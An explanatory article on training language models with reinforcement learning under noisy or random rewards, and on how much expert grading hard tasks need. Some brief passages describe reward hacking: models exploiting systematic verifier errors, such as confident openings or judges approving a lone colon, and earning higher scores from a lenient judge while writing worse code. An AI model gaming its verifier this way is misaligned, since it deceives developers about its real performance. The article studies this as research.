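# Does Tolerance of Noisy Rewards Mean That Hard Tasks Need Little Expert Oversight?

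## How reward, noise and expert checking work in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a verifier gives the attempt a score (the reward), and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier can be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, another language model, or a person. Since about 2024, AI developers have relied on this method to improve the reasoning of large language models, above all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check results at almost no cost.

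Verifiers make mistakes, so the rewards they give are sometimes wrong. Researchers call such rewards noisy. Experiments since 2025 have found that language models can improve when many of their rewards are wrong, and that some improve even when the rewards are random. The finding matters most for hard tasks where the only trustworthy verifier is a human expert. If training can tolerate many wrong rewards, perhaps experts could check a few outputs and leave the rest to a cheaper verifier. Researchers disagree about whether that follows, and understanding why requires knowing what a reward does in a training step.

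### One training step

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a GRPO step into sampling, scoring, normalization and update.

Take a competition mathematics problem and a group of eight attempts. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose that two are right. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt, a measure of how much better it scored than the group's average:

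advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then changes the model's parameters to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Most versions also limit how much a single update can change the model, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

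Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare in its group. If only one of eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if seven are right, each has an advantage of only +0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing in either case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most attempts in a group share a score, the group's contribution to the update shrinks toward zero, however many of the attempts were wrong.

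How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. At 10%, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups, and at 1% they fail in 92%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single task with pass rate p and independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task with a 1% pass rate therefore has a pass@8 of about 8% but a pass@256 of about 92%. This is why researchers often treat pass@k at large k as a rough measure of what a model can do at all, rather than what it does reliably.

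In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, training can make correct solutions more common only if the language model already produces some, so a task with a pass rate of exactly zero is never solved. But the mathematical model follows one task in isolation. A real language model uses the same parameters for every task, so practice on easier problems might raise the pass rate on a hard one above zero.

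### Wrong rewards and the net signal

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct output that it does not reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give everyday examples of each in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error. A program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Some language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

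Write a for the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that get a reward, and b for the false negative rate, the share of right outputs that get none. A wrong output then earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. The gap between them is the net signal:

J = 1 − a − b

Since 1 − b is the same as a + J, one formula covers both kinds of output. Let the true reward t be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

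expected reward = a + J × t

The term a is the same for every attempt in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves, on average, the true reward multiplied by J. A verifier that rewards many wrong answers can therefore still push training in the right direction, provided it rewards right answers more often than wrong ones.

Gupta and Joshi report measured error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50. Rad and colleagues show that the average difference in advantage between right and wrong attempts is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a task with a 25% pass rate, a perfect verifier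 produces a difference of about 2.3. With the judge's error rates, the difference falls to about 1.0, so training still pushes the model toward right answers, but less than half as strongly.

At J = 1 the verifier is perfect. At J = 0 right and wrong outputs earn the same reward on average, so the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong outputs earn more on average. Researchers often simulate noise by starting with accurate verdicts and flipping a share f of them at random, which gives J = 1 − 2f. Flipping 40% of the verdicts therefore gives a J of 0.2, and flipping 50% gives a J of 0.

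Noise also affects groups that would otherwise have contributed nothing to the update. If all eight attempts are wrong and the false positive rate is 10%, at least one attempt gets a reward 57% of the time, and the program then reinforces a wrong solution. Over many groups, these random mistakes don't push the updates in a consistent direction, but they add the most noise on hard tasks, where correct solutions are rarest.

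This arithmetic assumes that the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the output is right. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the task or the output, so it repeats. If a judge approves anything that opens with a confident phrase, a model can learn to exploit the error by opening with that phrase. A J measured before training may then be a poor guide, because training changes which outputs the verifier checks.

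### Four meanings of little supervision

People who say that a model learned with little supervision may mean that it had few tasks, few graded outputs, unreliable grades, or no outside grades. These cases require very different work from experts. For example, a training run on 500 tasks that visits each task 25 times, with eight attempts per visit, produces 100,000 outputs.

A run with few tasks might use five problems instead of 500. If each has a definite answer, an expert writes five reference answers and a program compares every attempt with them. The whole run then needs only five expert judgements, where a judgement means either grading one output or writing one reference answer. This saving depends on the task having an answer that a program can match. A legal memo or a research report has no such answer, so someone has to judge each new attempt.

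With few graded outputs, the 500 tasks remain but experts grade only, say, 1,000 of the 100,000 attempts. If they pick those attempts at random, this is spot-checking. The developer must then either discard the other 99,000, which leaves a much smaller training run, or use some other verifier to grade them.

When grades are unreliable, all 100,000 attempts still get a grade, but some of the grades are wrong. The flipped-reward experiments test this case by making grades less accurate without reducing their number. The researchers usually start with a correct answer key for every task and then corrupt the grades on purpose, so any expert work the task needed was finished before the noise was added.

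Finally, a run can do without outside grades. In majority-vote reward, the program rewards each attempt that agrees with the model's own most common answer. In random reward, it assigns the scores by chance. Because neither reward adds information about correctness, any improvement has to come from the model or the training procedure.

Most experiments vary only one of these four, and much of the dispute comes from treating a result about one as a result about another. A model can learn from 100,000 verdicts of which 40% are wrong, but this does not show that it can learn from 1,000 good verdicts. Connecting the two requires a cheap verifier for the remaining 99,000 outputs and some reason to believe that its J is above zero on the hard task, which also takes experts to determine.

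### What expert grading costs

Long research reports are one example of a hard task with scarce verifiers. When an AI system searches the literature on a technical question and writes a report of several pages, only someone who works in the field can tell whether the report is sound. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check such reports. Each specialist proposed six research questions from a field in which they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to settle, so the specialists checked a sample of 40 claims per report. Even with these concessions, they classified only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly.

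Overall ratings are quicker than claim-by-claim checks. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues paid five experts, four of them with doctorates, an average of $31 an hour to compare reports on scientific questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also scored each report on relevance, completeness and use of citations, the work took 90 minutes. Two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on 55% of the pairwise comparisons, counting a tie as a separate verdict. Other professional work takes about as long to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from many occupations, each comparison took experts more than an hour on average.

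At the faster of Hwang and colleagues' two rates, grading one report takes about 15 minutes, so grading a GRPO group of eight takes two hours. A training run needs thousands of groups. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write short stories and research plans with a grade for every output, and used roughly 100,000 graded samples. They could do this because a stronger AI model did the grading in place of the human expert. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 grades would take a person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. That would cost about $775,000 at $31 an hour, or about $2.2 million at $86 an hour, the average that the recruitment company Mercor advertises for experts who grade AI work, according to Fortune (2026).

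A large AI company could pay that, but it would probably have more trouble finding enough qualified people. In a pilot for the *DeepFact* study, specialists in one branch of language-model research were often slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. If only a few dozen people understand a subject, a developer cannot get enough qualified graders just by hiring more scientists.

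In practice, developers and researchers use expert judgements sparingly and rely on a cheaper substitute inside the training loop. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of reports, with at least three on each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdicts as training data for automatic scoring criteria. An automatic judge can also make far more judgements than any panel of experts could. For Huang, Yan and colleagues' *DRBench Pro* (2026), 16 AI research agents each answered 144 research requests, and a language model judged every report against a checklist of about 300 items, producing roughly 700,000 verdicts. The model's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators.

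### The dispute in late 2026

AI models have become very good at tasks with checkable answers but have lagged on open-ended work, which is harder to score. The evaluation organization METR tested models on both kinds of work for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for using them as cheap judges.

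Optimists argue that training averages over so many attempts that grades need only be right more often than chance, so a few expert checks can be enough even on hard tasks. Some critics reply that gains under noisy or random reward come only from elicitation, meaning more reliable use of abilities the model already has, and are no evidence that poor grades can teach new ones. Other critics argue that the gains occur only on tasks the model already solves some of the time, so tasks beyond its reach may need as much accurate expert judgement as ever.

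## The case that noisy reward lets experts check very little

The optimists' argument has four premises:

1. Training moves a model toward right answers whenever the verifier rewards right outputs more often than wrong ones, that is, whenever J is above 0.
2. Random errors cancel out over many thousands of attempts. They slow training down but do not change where it ends, so a developer can make up for them with more computing power.
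3. Even on a hard task, some cheap verifier has a J above 0. It might be a language model acting as judge, perhaps after training on a stock of earlier expert verdicts.
4. Experts can confirm that J is above 0 by grading a small number of outputs.

If all four are true, experts need to check only a small share of the outputs, however hard the task is.

The researchers who ran the main experiments have argued for parts of this case, but their claims are about how accurate the rewards must be, not how few outputs an expert could grade. Rad and colleagues write that "additional compute can compensate for imperfect data label/reward signal". Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that their results make it easier to extend reinforcement learning to fields such as law and finance, where AI judges do the grading.

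The hope that errors will average out predates this work. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

### Flipped rewards in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they used a fixed probability to decide whether to flip the rewards for all four of the model's attempts. They trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network, instead of the group average, to estimate the expected reward.

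The model started at about 5% on MATH-500. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the rewards flipped. That flip rate gives a J of only 0.2, which was enough for about 95% of the gain. Training collapsed when the flip rate reached 50%, which makes J zero. Scores on two harder tests, in graduate-level science and competition mathematics, followed a similar pattern but fluctuated more.

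Scores levelled off within 150 training steps. At 128 problems per step, the model had trained on at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems by then, and probably on few of them more than once. Correct rewards on other problems therefore had to offset the wrong rewards on any one problem. This works only if the model is learning something the problems share, such as how to lay out a solution.

Lv and colleagues suspected this and tested it with a reward that ignored the model's answers. They listed 40 phrases common in the outputs of a well-trained model, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and gave the model a fortieth of a point for each one it used, with a penalty for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Its score later fell because it kept revisiting its own work until it ran out of space to state an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already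 learned to reason before reinforcement learning began. If a reward that ignores correctness gets a model to 70%, reaching 72% with noisy verdicts is weak evidence that the model learned much from the correct ones.

A positive J was also not always enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, which leaves a J of 0.4, its MATH-500 score dropped to 0. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters tolerated 40% flips, though it learned more slowly than the larger one. Lv and colleagues therefore limit their claim mainly to models that already reason well.

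### Why J = 0 is the turning point

Rad and colleagues explain the threshold with a mathematical model of how training changes the answers to a single task. When a language model attempts the task many times, most of its answers follow one of a few recurring approaches, which they call reasoning modes. On a programming task, one mode might sort a list before searching it, and another might fail to handle an empty list. The probabilities of the modes add up to 1, so one mode can become more likely only if others become less likely.

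Rad and colleagues describe this competition with replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use to model how fitter types spread through a population. A mode's fitness here is its average advantage, which, as before, is higher for right modes than for wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Let w be the total probability of the wrong modes, which is 1 minus the pass rate. With one right mode and one wrong mode, w changes at the rate

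dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. One factor of w(1 − w) is there because a group that is nearly all right or nearly all wrong offers little contrast to learn from. The other is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the program adjusts the model's parameters. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive while the model produces both kinds of answer, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above 0, wrong answers die out. When J is 0, the equation predicts no change, and only the luck of sampling moves the model. When J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

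The verifier's errors affect only the term J/σ, so they change only the speed of learning, which is what Rad and colleagues mean by "rate, not fate". Their rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as a perfect verifier. For a task with a 25% pass rate, the equation implies that flipping 40% of the rewards makes learning nearly six times slower. Difficulty slows learning far more. Even with a perfect verifier, the pass rate rises more than 100 times faster on a task the model solves half the time than on one it solves 1% of the time.

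The prediction also depends on leaving out the penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back toward the starting model. A lower J weakens the pull of the rewards, so noise changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems, without the penalty and with GRPO groups of eight. They corrupted each attempt's verdict separately and ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the results were:

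| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The turning point is where the theory predicts, and the fall just below zero is steep. Rad and colleagues think their software may have made it steeper by giving zero reward to any answer that exceeded the length limit.

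At a J of 0.3, the model gained 1.8 or 3.2 points, against 8.0 with clean rewards, so the table does not show noisy and clean training reaching the same final score. Rad and colleagues stopped training after two passes and say they don't know where longer runs would have ended.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra computing power closes the gap between training with noisy rewards and training with clean ones. They trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models with noisy rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and increased the number of attempts per problem. The gap persisted, and each increase in computing power helped much less than the one before. This counts against the second premise, at least for small models and when the extra computing power is used for more attempts per problem.

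The two groups of researchers also disagree about which errors do more harm. In the table, false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, and Rad and colleagues warn developers especially about false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false negatives did more harm.

Rad and colleagues' own formula suggests how both could be right. Suppose a model solves 13% of its attempts at a task, close to the average in the coding experiment before training. With a 70% false positive rate and no false negatives, J/σ is about 0.7. With a 70% false negative rate and no false positives, it is about 1.6, so learning is more than twice as fast. When most attempts are wrong, false positives reward many of them, whereas false negatives only withhold rewards from some of the few correct ones. Above a 50% pass rate, false negatives slow learning more, and even small models may solve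 grade-school problems more than half the time. Gupta and Joshi trace most of the conflicts between noise studies to the type of error, and the pass rate may explain some of the rest. If so, false positives are the greater danger on hard tasks, where pass rates are low.

### Noise in code and science tasks

Plesner and colleagues found much more tolerance of noise than Rad and colleagues did. They trained several models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using groups of 16 attempts. They scored the models by the share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for a whole group with a fixed probability and redrew the flips each time a problem came up.

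Qwen3 8B started at about 49% and peaked at 90.0% with clean rewards. It still reached 89.6% with 20% of groups flipped and 88.0% with 30% flipped. The losses became large at 40% flipped, where it reached 81.7%, and grew at 50%, where it reached 59.9%. That is still above the starting score, partly because the program also penalized answers without code, and the flips did not affect this penalty. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same model rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped.

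These averages are less exact than they look. Plesner and colleagues took the best score from each run, and all the code results depend on the same 90 problems. At 20% noise, the difference from clean training has a 95% confidence interval of −2.0 to +1.2 points. An earlier version of their analysis put the safe limit at 15% noise, but they no longer claim that the data establish a general threshold.

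Noise did more harm when it flipped the verdicts on single attempts than when it flipped whole groups. At a 10% noise rate, Qwen3 8B peaked at 88.6% with whole groups flipped, 86.4% with single attempts flipped, and 85.4% with single test results flipped. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, but the other 90% of groups still rank their attempts correctly, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. If each attempt has its own 10% chance of a flip, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one wrong verdict. Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they had assumed that flipping single outputs would hardly matter.

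This may help explain why Rad and colleagues saw larger losses. At a J of 0.7, their training runs lost more than a quarter of the gain from clean training, while those of Plesner and colleagues lost about 2% at the same J, with 15% of groups flipped. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and problems also differed. But an expert who grades outputs one at a time will make mistakes on single attempts, which is the more harmful pattern.

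Repetition also helped Plesner and colleagues. At 48 problems per step, a 260-step run uses each of the 374 problems about 33 times. With a 20% flip rate, the verdicts are right roughly 26 of those times and reversed the other 7, so the errors can cancel within a single problem. A mistake in an answer key would instead recur all 33 times.

### Training on a single problem

A developer can also save expert time by using fewer tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the full set.

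The run used one reference answer to grade about two million attempts. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts per copy, so a computer graded 1,024 attempts at each of 2,000 steps. The model was solving its training problem almost every time by step 100, but its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps after that.

Careful selection of problems turned out to matter little. Wang and colleagues did find their best problems by first training on all 1,209, which required a reference answer for each, and then ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each had varied during that run. But sixteen problems picked at random raised the average score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 22.4% to 40.2%, while the full set raised it to 42.8%. On the smaller model, most of the single problems they tried added roughly 30 points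 or more on MATH-500.

The exceptions matter more for hard tasks. One problem was so difficult that the model almost never solved it, and training on it added only 9 points. Training on another, which had a wrong reference answer, added 18. The problems that worked best were fairly easy. In one, about the wind pressure on a sail, the untrained model usually got every step right up to the last, a cube root, for which it gave the correct value of 12.7 more than half the time. The answer key had 12.8, and correcting it made little difference.

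Some of the gain did not depend on any answer. Wang and colleagues' training includes a term that encourages variety in the model's outputs, and this term alone, with no reward, added 27.4 points on MATH-500. They also attribute a large part of the improvement, whether from one problem or the full set, to the model learning the expected answer format. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less. Training on one problem raised its average across six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 raised it to 19.8%.

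So one expert judgement can sometimes replace a thousand, but most of the evidence comes from a model that could already nearly solve the problems.

### Cheap verifiers with real errors

On a hard task without an answer key, a developer would have to rely on a cheap verifier, which would make its own mistakes. Experiments with such verifiers are less encouraging than experiments with flipped rewards.

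Lv and colleagues used about 40,000 open-ended requests, each with two responses that people had compared for helpfulness. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how helpful people would find a response. The reward model could then use what it had learned from those comparisons to grade any number of new outputs, which is close to what the optimists propose doing with experts' judgments. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B separately with three versions of the reward model, which were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate.

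OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the results on 200 requests, and three graduate students who repeated the comparisons broadly agreed with it. The 85% version's wins exceeded its losses by only 4 percentage points against the 75% version, but by about 25 points against the 65% version. Because each pair contains one better and one worse response, accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% correspond to a J of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In mathematics, the same language model had done well at a J of 0.2. Accuracy may not be the whole explanation, since the weaker reward models also gave less varied scores, and Lv and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

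They found a partial remedy that needed no further human judgements. When they gave low-scoring responses a small bonus for using the reasoning phrases from their mathematics experiment, the 25-point margin shrank to 8.

Plesner and colleagues compared real and simulated errors on the same code problems. Instead of running the tests, they had a language model read the code and predict whether it would pass each one. A 30-billion-parameter judge was right about 85% of the time, and Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% when trained on its verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter judge was about 15 points less accurate, and Qwen3 8B reached only 70.4% when trained with it. Both scores come from single runs. Still, randomly flipping 30% of groups had lowered the score by about 2 points, while a judge that was wrong about as often lowered it by 20.

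The smaller judge approved most of the correct code but also a lot of incorrect code. The model being trained earned higher rewards from the smaller judge than from the larger one, but wrote worse programs. Plesner and colleagues at first concluded that developers should favour precision (the share of approved outputs that are correct) over recall (the share of correct outputs that the verifier approves).

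Plesner and colleagues later tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but applied each error to a whole group at once. If every wrong attempt in a group passes, or every right attempt fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the advantages are zero. Because the two errors have the same effect in this design, it cannot show which is worse, and they no longer present the preference for precision as a general rule.

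An optimist can accept all this and reply that a developer only needs to find a good enough judge, and that checking a judge takes little expert time. Suppose a judge rejects 35% of right outputs and approves 35% of wrong ones, which makes J 0.3. If experts accurately grade 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, the developer can estimate J to within about 0.13, enough to rule out a J of zero. If only one output in ten is right, experts must grade about 1,000 to find 100 right ones. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours, compared with 25,000 hours to grade all 100,000 outputs in a run. The developer would have to repeat the check as training changed the model's outputs, but even ten checks would take only a tenth of the time needed to grade every output.

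## The case that random reward only brings out existing ability

The optimists assume that a model which improves on noisy rewards has learned from the correct ones. One way to test this is to remove the correct rewards and measure how much of the improvement remains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on rewards from a random number generator, which makes J zero. The model improved almost three quarters as much as it did with true rewards.

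Critics of the optimists take this as a sign that random reward brings out ability the model already has. If they are right, we can learn little from experiments on such models about how much correct feedback a model needs to learn something hard.

### Gains without correct feedback

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem and changed only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and each reward raised its score:

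| Reward | Attempts that earn it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority-vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| True, one problem only | Those with the correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answer key | Those that match a common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all attempts, by chance | 21.4 |
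| Format | Those that put any answer in a box, as the model's instructions ask | 13.8 |

To make the wrong answer keys, Shao and colleagues kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that gave that answer. They suggest this could help because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning, and because the model had to state a clear answer to get any reward.

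Shao and colleagues randomly rewarded 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of attempts, and the model eventually gained roughly 15 to 20 points at each rate. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups contain any rewarded attempt. Only a rate of zero, which makes every advantage zero, left the model unchanged.

Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, improved with every reward except the random one. On Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, random reward mostly did nothing or lowered scores. The OLMo models improved substantially only with true reward. Shao and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' single-problem training on these other families and, with few exceptions, found no gain. However, they left out the term that encourages varied outputs, which Wang and colleagues had found helpful.

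The gains also shrank on new questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the test used 30 questions from each year. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with true reward and 10.2 with random reward. True reward had a clear advantage on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the models' training data ended, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points on such a small test may mean nothing.

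### A habit of writing code

If the model did not learn from the reward which answers were right, it must have changed in some other way. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, the way it wrote its solutions. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, which it could not run, so it predicted the output instead. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of those it wrote in words alone.

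Training with random reward raised the share of solutions that used code to 95.6%, and the other uninformative rewards raised it to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from words to code.

Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same change directly. When they made the untrained model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python," its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any solution that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, it was writing code more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy rose by at least as much as it had with the Python opening.

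Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without code, the format reward stopped helping, but rewards based on wrong answer keys still produced their full gain on MATH-500. Reduced repetition may also have contributed. Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves until they run out of space, and rewarding them for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

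With true reward, the share of solutions containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned something from true reward that it did not learn from the other rewards.

Part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. When Shao and colleagues put Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, about 2 points below its score after training with random reward. They also report that randomly picked prompts did not always help, so most meaningless passages would probably work less well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a related problem with the chat template, the standard markers that developers wrap around a user's message. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the template, and reinforcement learning largely raised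 its score to the level it had already reached without the template.

### How a random reward can change a model

In a group of 16 attempts with coin-flip rewards, each attempt is as likely to score above the group's average as below it, so its expected advantage is zero. This is true even if most of the attempts are right. Right answers are then the majority of both the rewarded and the unrewarded attempts, and the pushes toward and away from them cancel on average.

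The updates from random rewards cancel only on average, so each one still changes the model slightly, and by chance these changes can add up to a large one. But chance alone would not explain why the same model improves in repeated runs. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safety feature of GRPO, biases the random updates toward what the model already tends to do.

GRPO programs usually make several updates from one batch of attempts, eight in this case. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the program therefore tracks a ratio:

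R = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it

Clipping stops the updates from moving this ratio too far. With A for the attempt's advantage and the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the program tries to increase

min(R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) is R held between the two limits. If the advantage is positive, the token gets no further push upward once R passes 1.2. If it is negative, the token gets no further push downward once R drops below 0.8. Pushes back toward the starting probability always count.

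Suppose that the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Take a rare token, with a probability of 2%, and a likely one, with a probability of 85%, and let earlier updates from the same batch move each of them up or down by luck:

| Probability at the start | Probability now | R | Push if A = +1 | Push if A = −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.50 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
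| 85% | 95% | 1.12 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 85% | 65% | 0.76 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The rare token gets pushed back whether its probability rises or falls, but the likely token gets pushed back only when its probability falls, because it would need a probability of 102% to reach the upper limit. Any token that starts above about 83% also can't reach its upper limit. These tokens can keep the probability they gain by chance, while rare tokens tend to lose it, so over many steps the model should choose its most likely tokens even more often.

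Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habits include writing code, which happens to work well. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. They first offered clipping as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision of their paper they present clipping as the explanation.

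### Whether clipping is enough

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways and found no meaningful gain on average. Some runs without clipping still reached high scores. Two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs had less opportunity to improve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a different result with the same model, the same training problems and nearly the same settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They conclude that clipping cannot be driving the gains.

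They support this with a calculation that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it ignores the direction of the two parts. The ordinary part points a different way each time and averages out to zero, so a much smaller correction that always points the same way could still matter after hundreds of steps. The training runs are better evidence, but their results vary so much that a handful of runs cannot establish how much clipping helps on average. Both groups saw models improve without clipping, so it can't be necessary for every gain.

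Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters more. If c of the G attempts in a group are right, true reward would give the right ones a certain total lead over the group's average. Random reward loses, on average,

c × (G − c) / G

of that lead. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a model that is usually right has less to lose.

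But the loss is also 1.75 when only two attempts are right. The formula measures only how far random reward falls short of true reward. Under random reward, right attempts score no higher on average than wrong ones, however many there are. The formula might help explain why random reward does less harm to strong models, but it does not explain why they improve.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, also improved with random reward. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

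Chen and colleagues then replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions. With random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved on the easier set, but its performance now fluctuated with little overall gain, presumably because its most likely attempts were now wrong. This may be the paper's most important result for hard tasks. Two stronger models, including one with 32 billion parameters, still improved early in training.

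### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation, that Qwen models had seen the test questions during their original training. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question word for word 54.6% of the time and produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no questions and answered 2% correctly.

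This fits the AIME results, where random reward helped much more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones. Given 60% of a question's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones.

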